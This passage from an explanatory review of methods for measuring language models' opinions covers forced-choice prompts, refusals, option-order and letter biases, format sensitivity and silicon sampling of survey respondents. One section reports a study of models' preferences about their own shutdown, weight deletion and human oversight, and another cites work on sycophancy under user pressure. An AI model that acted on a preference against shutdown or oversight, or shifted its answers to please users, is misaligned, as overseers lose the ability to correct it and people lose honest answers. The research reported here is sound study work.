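| Llama 2 Chat, three sizes | 6.5% to 45.2% | Plain instructions worked, threats of harm did not |
| Mistral 7B, version 1 | 75.8% | 100% valid with every instruction |
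| Mistral 7B, version 2 | 71.0% | Mildest instruction worked best |

All 12 earlier studies had tested some version of GPT-3.5. The two versions tested in this experiment gave only one valid answer between them until they were instructed to choose an option. A published political compass position for such a model is therefore based almost entirely on answers it would not have given without that instruction.

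The instructions also affect which models a researcher can study. Röttger and colleagues excluded GPT-4 from their next two experiments because it gave too few valid answers, leaving GPT-3.5 and the first version of Mistral 7B. They asked these two models for their opinion in ten slightly different ways, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They used the instruction about losing a job, which produced 98.4% valid answers from GPT-3.5 and 100% from Mistral.

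Both models stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the compass, where economic and social scores are both negative, but their scores changed considerably with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked how Mistral "perceives" the statements instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it perceives the statements, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. For each model, the largest difference between two wordings was greater than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020.

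The total scores also hide contradictions on individual statements. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. A study that used only one wording would have reported one of these answers as the model's opinion.

In the last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the four options and asked the models to give their opinion on each statement in free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched the researchers' almost perfectly in a check of 200 texts. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. The wording still mattered in free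 text, producing contradictory answers on 13 statements for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral.

Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement. If the free text had revealed a different ideology, we would expect some changes in that direction, since the statements come from both sides of politics. The one-way pattern suggests that the models agreed too readily in the multiple-choice format, disagreed too readily in free text, or both. Röttger and colleagues report that most of the changes moved the models to the right on economics and towards the libertarian end on social questions, but this may be a side effect of the test's wording.

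The free-text prompts also forced a choice, because they asked for a clear stance. They gave the model a role too, such as a person starting a blog, which is closer to writing on a user's behalf than to stating a view of its own. The experiment therefore shows that the format changes which side a model takes when it has to take one, but not what it would write if it could stay neutral. The evidence on formats is also mixed, since Didenko and colleagues cite work by Moore and colleagues that found answers relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions.

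Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to, its choice does not justify conclusions about its political values. Forced answers are still worth studying, because users can also insist on a one-word answer, and a leaning that appears only under pressure may affect how a model ranks or summarises arguments. But the researcher has to show that the leaning holds under different wordings and appears in those other tasks. On the Political Compass Test, much of the leaning did not persist when the wording changed.

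### Missing data, trained policy or position

In a survey of people, someone who doesn't answer a question often still has an answer. A voter who won't tell a pollster whom she voted for has still voted for somebody, so it makes sense to estimate her choice. "Don't know" is more ambiguous. The person may have no view, not understand the question or prefer not to say, and people tend to choose "don't know" more often when it is listed as an option. Pollsters sometimes ask undecided voters which way they lean, but they can report these answers separately from those of decided voters.

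When a model simulates a real respondent, a refusal is missing data in this sense, because that person's actual answer exists. When the question is about the model's own view, it is much less clear that a model that refuses has an underlying answer. The bounds of 30% and 80% in the earlier example assume that it has one. Without that assumption, there is nothing to estimate, and the complete result is 30% agreement, 20% disagreement and 50% refusal.

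There is good evidence that many refusals come from training. The disclaimers that Röttger and colleagues collected typically used phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". The second version of Mistral 7B refused more often than the first, which Wang and colleagues attribute to stronger safety measures. In GlobalOpinionQA, the disclaimer disappeared when the researchers asked how someone from Russia would answer the question about unmarried sex, so the topic alone had not triggered it. The model then chose "Morally unacceptable", with the explanation that Russians tend to hold conservative views.

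A refusal that comes from training may still express a position. Training also shapes a model's other answers, and nobody excludes those for that reason. Santurkar and colleagues write that any response, including a refusal, encodes an opinion. Röttger and colleagues call neutrality and ambivalence perfectly valid views of a statement, and point out that they count as invalid answers on the Political Compass Test only because it has no option for them.

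If stability is the test of a position, some refusals meet it better than forced answers do. GPT-4 almost never chose an option under any of the four instructions, including the one about the grandmother, while GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B changed sides when a single word in the question changed. The comparison is imperfect because Röttger and colleagues did not test GPT-4 on the same ten wordings. Even a very stable refusal may not express a view on the subject. For example, Qwen's statements about real-time information are hard to read as a position on immigration or disability rights, however often the model repeats them.

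## How much of the score comes from the question format

Even when a model chooses an option every time, its choice can depend on details that carry no meaning, such as which option comes first and which letter labels it. Researchers can measure these effects and remove some of them. A harder problem is that other ways of finding out what a model favors can give quite different results from a multiple-choice poll.

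### One statement in two orders

Suppose a model has to respond to a statement by choosing A or B. When A means "agree", it picks A with a probability of 0.8. When the researcher swaps the options so that A means "disagree", it still picks A with a probability of 0.7. (The figures are invented.)

| Meaning of A | Probability of A | Agreement with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.80 | 80% |
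| Disagree | 0.70 | 30% |
| Average of both orders | 0.75 | 55% |

A researcher who used only one order would report clear agreement or clear disagreement, depending on whether "agree" or "disagree" came first. Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of the letter A because each option is labeled A once. Across both orders, the model picked A 75% of the time, 25 points above an even split, while its agreement was only 5 points above.

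The average of 55% hides the difference between the two orders. A model that agreed 55% of the time in both orders would get the same average, so researchers should report the figure for each order as well. Swapping the options also doesn't correct for a tendency to agree with any statement. To detect that, researchers have to reverse the statement's meaning.

Averaging can shrink a real preference too. Suppose another model agrees 99% of the time when A means "agree" and 5% of the time when A means "disagree". The average is 52%, which looks like indifference. But suppose that the letter A multiplies the odds of choosing an option by a fixed factor f, and let c be the odds of agreement without any such effect. The odds are then c × f in one order and c / f in the other, so multiplying them together cancels f:

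c = √(99/1 × 5/95) ≈ 2.3

Odds of 2.3 to 1 mean agreement of about 70%. For the model in the table, the same calculation gives 57% instead of 55%, so the correction matters mainly when the letter has a strong effect. The correction also depends on the factor being the same in both orders, which may not be true.

Five options can appear in 120 orders. Didenko and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, which is to rotate the list until every option has been in every position once, using only five prompts. But a scale from "a lot" to "nothing at all" reads oddly when rotated, so many researchers reverse it instead. The middle option then stays in the middle, so any preference the model has for that position can still affect the score.

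*Beyond Marginal Distributions* reverses the scale in half of its samples. Before combining the two halves, the researchers found that their average answers differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They suggest that the effect may be this large because their model, Phi-3-mini, is small.

### The preference for A in 43 models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, applied this test to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance, work and income. They scored the answers from first-token probabilities, as Santurkar and colleagues had done, and compared them with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

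The first test presented the answer options in the Census Bureau's order. People's answers divide almost evenly on sex, but most people answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. Each base model, however, spread its answers about equally widely on both questions, and larger models generally spread theirs more widely on every question. This suggested that the answers depended more on the model's tendency to choose particular option letters than on the content of the question.

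The researchers then shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and calculated

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

Here P(A) is the average probability of the label A over all the orders and k is the number of options. A model with no such bias scores zero, and the model in the table above scores 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Instruction tuning did not noticeably weaken it. On the question about sex, GPT-2 could appear to represent a population with too many women or too few, depending on the order of the options.

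In this test, A always labeled the first option. To separate the effect of the letter from that of the position, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also shuffled the letters for some of the base models, so that A might label the third option. Both effects were significant on most questions, but the preference for the letter was more common and declined less as model size increased.

Small models may favor "A" because it so often begins an English sentence. When "B" was replaced with "I", which begins sentences even more often, the small models preferred "I". Switching to labels with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, reduced the letter effect somewhat, but the models' preference for certain positions became stronger. Researchers who change the labels therefore still need to vary the order of the answers.

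Other models are biased toward other letters. Zheng and colleagues, cited by Didenko and colleagues, gave models 1,000 exam questions with the correct answers spread evenly across the four letters. LLaMA-30B chose A most often (34.6%) and D least often (15.8%), while GPT-3.5 chose C most often (32.3%). Telling the models that the options were in random order did not remove the bias. Leaving out the letters and scoring the text of the options reduced it considerably, but this method brings back the problems with length and competing wordings.

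Results for recent models are mixed. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies how models change their verdicts under pressure from a user, finds that order and label effects are mostly small. The exception is GPT-5 mini, which favored the last option by 23.3 percentage points in yes-or-no questions and by 12.9 points in forced choices, but favored the first by 15.8 points when asked to restate its view openly. A correction estimated in one format could therefore make the error worse in another.

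*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports systematic order effects on four-option OpinionQA questions in every model tested, though the effects were modest for Gemma 12B. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some current models, including some that reason before they answer, still have an extreme preference for one answer on yes-or-no questions about logic and probability. Researchers therefore need to check each model they use, including new ones.

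### What is left after shuffling the options

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders of the answer options, the base models' answers became almost evenly divided on every question, regardless of model size. The earlier differences between large and small models had come mostly from their preferences for certain letters and positions.

Instruction-tuned models, by contrast, gave nearly even answers on some questions and clearly uneven answers on others, though their answers were generally still more evenly divided than people's. The less even answers were not consistently closer to the census figures. Tuning clearly helped only in the largest models. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

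A strong preference for one letter can hide a moderate preference for one answer, so a model whose answers split evenly after averaging may still be responding to the question's content. This may explain some of the results for small models, which had the strongest A-bias. It is a weaker explanation for the larger base models, whose answers were often close to even before averaging.

The census questions are also an odd test of opinions. "What is this person's sex?" has no right answer if the prompt doesn't describe anyone. 50/50 is a sensible guess for that question, but a much worse one for whether the person has recently given birth. The researchers tried prompts that named the survey or told the model to answer as if it lived in an American household, but the results hardly changed.

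When a model splits its answers 50/50 on every two-option question, its alignment scores show how divided each group is, but not whose opinions the model shares. Suppose group X splits 55/45 and group Y splits 80/20. With Santurkar and colleagues' formula, the model's alignment is 0.95 with X and 0.70 with Y. A third group that split 20/80, and so held the opposite view to Y, would also get 0.70.

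Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed closest to whichever group's answers were most evenly divided, first in the census data and then in the surveys used by Santurkar and colleagues and by Durmus and colleagues. This pattern also affects comparisons between countries. In the Pew polls, moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics have the most evenly divided answers in their categories, and base models had matched these groups best in Santurkar and colleagues' study. The widowed and the over-65s, two groups the models matched poorly, have the least evenly divided answers in theirs.

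This explanation is simpler than the idea that some groups wrote more of the training data, but it may not cover every model. Llama 2 70B Chat and two tuned Llama 3 models did not follow the pattern when the options stayed in their original order. The newer models that Liu and colleagues tested also put most of their probability on a few options, although averaging over several option orders might spread it out. Researchers can check for the problem by comparing models with an imaginary respondent who chooses at random. On the Pew polls, the models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested were closer to this respondent than to any of the 60 demographic groups.

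### Whether models share human response biases

People are sensitive to question format too. They tend to favor early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. Some agree with statements regardless of content, which is called acquiescence. If a survey does not offer "don't know", people who would have chosen it may move toward the middle of the scale, which survey researchers call opinion floating.

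*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models for effects of question format. They used 2,578 pairs of questions, with the two questions in each pair differing in one feature, such as the order of the options. The models generally did not change their answers in the way people do. They were also sensitive to changes that make no significant difference to people, such as typing errors. Training on human preferences made models less sensitive to changes that bias people but more sensitive to those that do not.

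The same 2026 paper cites a study by Braun that used 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts. In English, the models leaned toward "No", the opposite of human acquiescence. The usual correction assumes that a high rate of agreement may be a sign of acquiescence, so it would adjust these models' scores in the wrong direction.

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested nine instruction-tuned models, most of them from 2024. They made eleven altered versions of each of 62 questions from the World Values Survey. The changes included reversing the scale, adding or removing a middle option, removing "don't know", introducing typos and rewording the question. Each model answered the original and each altered version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 answers.

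Rupprecht and colleagues found that all nine models favored the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. This seems to contradict the preference for A, but Rupprecht and colleagues collected written answers instead of token probabilities and labeled the options with numbers instead of letters. In their example, "Very important" changes from option 1 to option 5 when the scale is reversed, so a preference for high numbers would look the same as a preference for the last position.

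The other human biases appeared only in some models. Adding a middle option moved the larger models' answers toward the middle but had no consistent effect on the smaller ones. Removing "don't know" moved some of the smaller models' answers slightly toward the middle and hardly changed those of most larger models. Rewording the question and reversing the scale at the same time had the largest effect on almost every model.

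Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers to more than half of the questions after they were altered, compared with fewer than 5% for Llama 3.2 1B. Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust. But their measure exaggerates the difference because it requires a perfect match between two sets of 25 answers. A model that splits 50/50 between two options would produce identical counts only 11% of the time with an unchanged prompt. The smaller models gave more varied answers to the same prompt, so they would have had fewer perfect matches even if the questions had not been altered.

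If a model favored the last option as often as people do in telephone interviews, a researcher could simulate a telephone poll more accurately, because the simulation would contain the same error as the real data. But the match would not help the researcher learn the model's own position. Pollsters vary the order of the options to remove this error from people's answers, and it is just as uninformative in a model's answers. The cause may also be different. Survey researchers attribute some order effects to people settling for a satisfactory answer to save effort, whereas the experiment with the letter "I" suggests that the model's bias comes from how often letters begin English sentences.

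In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues found that models' answers to personality questionnaires also show social desirability bias, the human tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Such answers can be consistent and still wrong, like the heights people overstate on dating websites.

### Beyond the order of the options

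Order and labels are only a small part of the format. *The Generation Gap* (2024) tried eight prompts on 249 World Values Survey questions, and the answers to 56.3% of the questions were inconsistent. Many of the differences were small, since on 95.5% of the questions more than half of the answers were the most common option or one next to it. The study averaged the answers across the eight prompts, but all eight contained survey questions with fixed answers, so the average cannot show what the results of a different kind of test would be.

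STONIC, a study described by Didenko and colleagues, tested 14 model configurations and compared each one's ranking of values from a standard questionnaire with its ranking from free-text responses to situations. The median correlation was 0.04, so one ranking was almost no help in predicting the other.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tried to calculate how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the format used to obtain it. Hung, an independent researcher, wrote the paper for a research sprint, a short event for quick projects. The paper concerns AI systems' preferences about their own treatment, so its figures do not apply directly to opinion polls, but its method can be used with any kind of questionnaire.

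Earlier studies of such preferences disagreed. Mazeika and colleagues reported that models have coherent preferences, while Mikaelson and colleagues found them in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and category they tested. These studies used different models, outcomes and instruments, so nobody could tell which of these caused the disagreement. Hung put the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight, to the same eight models with five instruments:

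- a forced choice between two described situations
- a task in which the model collects points until the cost, stated in numbers, becomes too high
- the same kind of task with the cost stated in words
- a request for the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another
- a request to predict a choice that it is about to make.

Every combination was run five times. Forced choices and predictions gave a score for how strongly the model favored each outcome, the point-collecting tasks gave the level at which the model stopped, and the trading request gave an exchange rate. Because these measures have different units, Hung standardised the scores for each model and instrument to give them the same average and spread.

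Some models gave too few usable answers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered every time, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave a usable answer to 63.3% of the prompts and refused 18.4%. Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 trained by another company, gave usable answers to 37.1%. It rarely refused, but many of its replies were in the wrong format or ran past the length limit.

Refusals also depended on the question format. When the prompt asked for an exchange rate, 71.9% of answers were usable and 8.6% were refusals. When the task stated costs in words, 92.3% of answers were usable. Claude's usable answers to the exchange-rate prompt were hard to interpret because it gave a rate of exactly zero for every outcome that could be scored, which could mean that it would not trade at all or that it was avoiding the question.

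The analysis required a score for every combination, so Hung left out Claude, Hermes and Llama 3.1 70B. The main results cover only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They do not show whether models that avoid these questions differ from models that answer them.

### Dividing up the variance

Generalisability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, treats each measurement as one of many that a researcher could have made. Another instrument or another run might have produced a different score. The theory divides the variance in scores among these sources and uses the result to estimate how well a finding would hold up under new conditions.

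Suppose one model favors human oversight more than the other models do. If this is true with all five instruments, it counts toward the interaction of model and outcome. If it is true only with forced choices, it counts toward the interaction of model, instrument and outcome. Hung found this division:

| Source | What it means | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All models favor some outcomes, with every instrument | 17.9% |
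| Instrument and outcome | An instrument raises or lowers an outcome for all models | 29.7% |
| Model and outcome | A model differs from the others with every instrument | 2.7% |
| Model, instrument and outcome | A model differs from the others only with some instruments | 18.6% |
| Repeats | The answer changes when nothing else does | 31.1% |

The main result uses only the two sources of variance that distinguish one model's preferences from another's. The combination of model and outcome has a variance of 0.0279, and the combination of model, instrument and outcome has a variance of 0.1963. The instrument's share is 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for differences that persist across instruments. Where models appear to differ in what they prefer, then, most of the difference depends on how the researcher asked. These percentages are shares of the two sources combined,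 not of all the variance in the scores.

Small samples can produce such a result by chance, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the instrument made no difference. The share attributed to the instrument still averaged 27.8%, and it exceeded 36.5% in only 5% of the simulations. The highest share was 44.2%, well below 87.6%.

The generalisability coefficient estimates how much of the variance in a model's measured preferences reflects differences that would persist with other instruments and new runs:

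G = V(mo) / [V(mo) + V(mio)/n + V(r)/(n × k)]

V(mo) is the variance for model and outcome, V(mio) is the variance for model, instrument and outcome, and V(r) is the variance between repeats. There are n instruments and k repeats with each. With five instruments and five repeats with each, the coefficient is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348. With one instrument and one run, it is only 0.051.

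Repeating the same prompts does little to raise the coefficient, because repetition reduces only the last term. Ten repeats instead of five would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while ten instruments instead of five would raise it to 0.516. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar calculation by Žatuchin, in which increasing the repeats from one to 20 raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Hung estimates that a study with five repeats would need about 38 instruments to reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases.

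That estimate assumes the five instruments were chosen at random from all possible ones, but they were not. Forced choices and predictions of those choices ranked the outcomes almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), and the two point-collecting tasks also agreed well (0.86). But forced choices had a correlation of only 0.01 with the task that gave costs in numbers, and −0.29 with the task that gave costs in words. Hung had to write part of the prompts for the task with costs in words, and a scale reversed by mistake could explain the negative correlation. If researchers reached 38 instruments by making small changes to forced-choice prompts, they would probably get 38 similar answers and learn little about other kinds of instruments.

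Standardising the scores also removes any overall difference between models, so the study cannot show whether one model is generally more willing to accept these outcomes than another. It can also make small differences look large. Gemini gave an exchange rate of exactly zero in 96% of its answers, but after standardising, the few other answers give its scores as much spread as a full set of varied answers would. This exaggeration does not seem to have produced the main result, since the instrument's share stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung left out any one instrument or any one of the five models.

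The coefficient also varied widely between outcomes. For human oversight, it was 0.894, so the differences between models were much the same with every instrument. Hung found no consistent differences between models for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation or keeping memories between conversations. The models may still have preferences about these outcomes. For example, they could all have the same preference, or the five instruments could be unsuitable for detecting their preferences.

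Didenko and colleagues report more encouraging results. In GYROval, models largely kept their ranks when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, even though their scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. This is compatible with Hung's result because every GYROval question uses the same two-option format, and a ranking that is stable within one format can still change in another. The score shifts show that "model X is more traditional than model Y" may be a safer claim than one about how traditional model X is.

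### When the researcher can choose among set-ups

If the set-up affects the result, a researcher who tries several may report the one with the most attractive result, even without intending to mislead anyone. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, examined how much freedom researchers have to do this in studies that use models to simulate people. The 85 people in his study had answered two questionnaires, one about whether the world is just and one about their feelings toward Black and white Americans. Nine models then answered in their place, in 252 set-ups that differed in the model, the temperature or reasoning setting, the amount of personal information, and the way the questions were grouped.

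The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated people, depending on the set-up. A researcher could therefore have reported a strong positive relationship, none or a negative one. The most accurate set-up used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. Changing only the temperature to 0.5 gave 0.00, and changing it to 1.5 gave −0.18.

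Only part of this variation comes from the format. The 252 set-ups include different models, which may differ in how well they simulate people. Each set-up also produced only one set of answers for 85 people, so the correlations would vary somewhat by chance. The human correlation is uncertain for the same reason, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the real people into two halves, the correlations in the halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulated correlations differed from the real ones (0.26).

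His second study is more convincing because it uses 500 people and a published result. Argyle and colleagues had reported in 2023 that GPT-3 could reproduce the relationships among answers in an American election survey. Cummins measured the correlation between the simulated relationships and the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The original GPT-3 data scored 0.72. Of the 66 set-ups he tried, 53 produced enough answers to analyse, and their scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Some of these scores came from very few complete cases, but the range was still 0.23 to 0.78 among set-ups with at least 100.

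No set-up was best for everything. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full personal information did best in the election survey, but was among the worse set-ups at reproducing the correlation in the first study. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones. A researcher therefore cannot just copy the settings from a successful paper on another subject.

Cummins recommends choosing the set-up with half of the human data and testing it on the other half. In the election survey, the best set-up scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. With the 85 people, the best set-up matched the correlation in the first half almost exactly but missed by 0.38 in the second, so the method needs a fairly large human sample. He also advises researchers to decide in advance which set-ups are reasonable and to publish the results of all of them.

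A researcher studying a model's own opinions has no human data to test against, so she can follow only the second piece of advice. If reasonable set-ups produce different results, she has to report the differences as part of her findings.

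## One respondent or many simulated ones

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in 60 of 100 conversations and "no" in the other 40. A researcher who has settled on a format and a rule for refusals still has to decide what the 60% describes. It might be one respondent's uncertainty, the division of opinion in a population, or an estimate of how people would answer.

### Four readings of a 60/40 answer

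The model could be a single respondent who is unsure, which is how Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) treat models in *Utility Engineering*. They ask a model to choose between the same two outcomes many times and measure the strength of its preference by how often it picks each one. They argue that current models' choices are consistent enough with one another to show that the models have value systems of their own and do more than repeat opinions from their training data.

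The 60% could also describe a population in which six people out of ten would say yes. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, argue that a language model's text comes from many distributions, each of which can resemble the answers of a real group of people. The model's overall answer is then an average:

P(yes) = Σ P(b) P(yes | b)

Here b is a backstory, a description of a person, and P(b) is the weight the model gives to people of that kind. Argyle and colleagues do not expect these weights to match the American population, because people who write on the internet are not typical of it. They therefore take the backstories from a representative survey and have the model answer once for each, a method they call silicon sampling.

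A third view is that the model can play many characters and the prompt affects which of them answers. Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbots as engaged in role play, and Kovač and colleagues describe a model as a superposition of perspectives. The training text comes from a huge number of writers, and a model has to be able to continue text by any of them. On this view, a 60/40 split in answers shows which characters this prompt tends to produce, and another prompt could produce different ones. The characters need not appear in the same proportions as people with those opinions.

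Finally, the model could be a forecaster who estimates that 60% of people would say yes. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests instruction-tuned models in this role by asking them for percentages. The estimate can be right or wrong, but it does not commit the forecaster to either answer.

### Why a single question cannot decide

Suppose a model's answers split 50/50 on each of two yes/no questions. The model may represent two groups of respondents, one answering yes to both questions and the other answering no to both, or each answer may be an independent coin toss.

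| | Yes to both | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Coin tosses | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If shares p and q say yes to the two questions, the share that says yes to both can lie anywhere within these limits:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(yes to both) ≤ min(p, q)

If 60% answer yes to each of two questions, anywhere from 20% to 60% could answer yes to both. The results for each question alone would be the same across that range.

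Asking each question in a separate conversation does not help, however often the researcher repeats it. Even if the model picks a character c at the start of each conversation and sticks to it, the next conversation starts with a new one. The researcher has no reason to pair any particular answer to the first question with any particular answer to the second. If she pairs them at random, she gets P(yes₁) × P(yes₂), or 25% in the example, whether or not there are two camps. Only a conversation that contains both questions can show the link:

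P(yes to both) = Σ P(c) P(yes₁ | c) P(yes₂ | c)

But when both questions are asked in the same conversation, the model's first answer is part of the input for its second. A model that doesn't simulate separate camps of respondents could pick its first answer at random and then match it, which would produce the same 50/0/0/50 pattern as two real camps.

A researcher can easily detect some kinds of copying by also asking the second question alone. If 30% of the answers are "yes" when it is asked alone, but 60% are "yes" when it follows a question that gets 60% "yes", the model is probably repeating its first answer, because picking a character would not change the overall share. This check fails when each question gets 50% "yes" on its own. The researcher can also reverse the wording of the second question, so that a person with consistent views who said "yes" to the first has to say "no" to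 the second. This catches a model that repeats the word "yes", but not one that adjusts its second answer to agree with the meaning of the first. People are often less consistent than that second kind of model, so correlations between answers that are much stronger than in human data are a warning sign.

### What each reading predicts

| Reading | Repeated runs | Several questions in one conversation | Spread of answers | Persona prompts |
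|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure respondent | About 60/40 with any neutral wording | Firm views stay the same in every conversation | Wide only on questions where the model is unsure | Change the performance, but not the answers without a persona |
| Divided population | About 60/40 | Answers go together as they do among people | As wide as in the population | Give each group's split, and the groups add up to 60/40 |
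| Many characters | The split changes with the prompt | Answers fit the character | Depends on the characters the prompt suggests | Change the answers a great deal |
| Forecaster | The same estimate each time | No link unless the researcher asks about combinations | Wide in stated percentages, narrow in single answers | Change the estimate |

A forecaster who must give one answer will choose the most likely one, so she says "yes" every time even if she expects only 60% of people to say it. The effects of persona prompts are less useful for telling the readings apart, because a respondent with firm views can also play a role. Links and spread are more informative, and most of the evidence concerns them.

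### GPT-3 as a sample of American voters

Argyle and colleagues tested silicon sampling on GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. In one of their studies, they wrote a backstory for each respondent in the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020 from up to ten characteristics, including race, gender, age, party and ideology. They then gave GPT-3 the backstory with an unfinished sentence about the person's vote, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the Republican and Democratic candidates.

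| Election | Republican share, real respondents | Republican share, GPT-3 | GPT-3 chose the respondent's candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it contained nothing about the results of the 2020 election. But the backstories included party and ideology, which nearly determine many Americans' votes. GPT-3 predicted the votes of strong partisans correctly 97% of the time, and those of independents only 53% to 62% of the time, not much better than chance.

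*ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites a follow-up study in which GPT-3.5's accuracy was only slightly over 60% when party and ideology were left out. The paper compares this with "over 90%" for the original study, but that figure seems to be a correlation, not the share of votes predicted correctly, which would make the real drop smaller.

The researchers also counted every probability above 50% as a Republican vote, so a backstory with a 60% chance of voting Republican became one definite Republican voter. The agreement figures show that GPT-3 often picked the more likely candidate, but not whether its probabilities matched how people with the same backstory were divided.

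Another study by Argyle and colleagues comes closer to testing the links between answers to different questions. They gave GPT-3 a person's real answers to all but one of a set of questions from 2016, had it predict the missing answer, and repeated this for each question. They measured the links with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. GPT-3's links were weaker than the human ones by 0.026 on average, which the researchers call "a stunning correspondence".

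The average makes the match look closer than it was, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Also, 20 of the 110 comparisons involve age, and the researchers apparently treated every year of age as a separate category. With 73 ages and 1,782 respondents, Cramér's V would be about √(72/1,782) = 0.20 even if age had no effect on the answers. All the values for age, human and simulated, lie between 0.18 and 0.25, so their agreement means little. In the other 90 comparisons, the published values differ by about 0.06 on average, ignoring direction, while the values for human respondents average only about 0.15.

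GPT-3 reproduced the strongest link, between party and vote, but the link was weaker than among people (0.37 against 0.48). When it predicted whether people talk about politics with family and friends, the link with their interest in politics was 0.16, compared with 0.40 among people.

GPT-3 was much less accurate about the share of people giving each answer. It predicted that 76% of the respondents were men, when 48% were, and that 97% were white, when 80% were. It also predicted that 52% of voters chose "someone else" over Clinton and Trump, when 8% did. In the voting study, it could choose only between the two main candidates, but here the list of options ended with "someone else". A simulated sample can therefore get many of the links roughly right but be badly wrong about how many people give each answer.

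GPT-3's prompts included the person's other answers, so its predictions might have been too consistent with them, which would exaggerate the links between answers. To check this, the researchers compared the predictions with one another instead of with the human answers. Each prediction came from a separate run, so none could influence another, and the pattern was still very similar. When the researchers repeated the study at a temperature of 0.001, which is close to greedy decoding, GPT-3 predicted that every respondent was white, and the links became too strong.

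### Samples with too little variety

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate 30 samples of 200 random Americans each. The samples averaged 49.9% women, close to the census figure of 50.9%. But one sample was 21% Black, compared with about 12% in the census. GPT-3.5 gave the correct share when the researchers asked for it directly, so it could produce the figure but did not follow it when generating people.

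The samples were also too similar to one another. Zhou and colleagues compared ten batches using the F statistic, which averages about 1 for independent random samples. It was 0 for gender, 0.12 for education and 0.19 for age. Independent random samples would produce a value as low as 0.12 only about once in 1,000 comparisons, but the researchers took the lack of significant differences as evidence that the batches were independent. GPT-3.5 seems to have written balanced lists of people instead of drawing them at random.

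The researchers then had GPT-3.5 answer World Values Survey questions while simulating people with particular demographic characteristics. They repeated a question if the reply was unclear or gave no answer, so the recorded answers are partly forced choices.

| Standard deviation of the answers | Real Americans | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes or individual effort (1 to 10) | 2.84 | 1.25 |
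| Government or personal responsibility (1 to 10) | 2.97 | 1.37 |
| Children suffer if their mother works (1 to 4) | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Men make better political leaders (1 to 4) | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Men make better business executives (1 to 4) | 0.71 | 0.33 |

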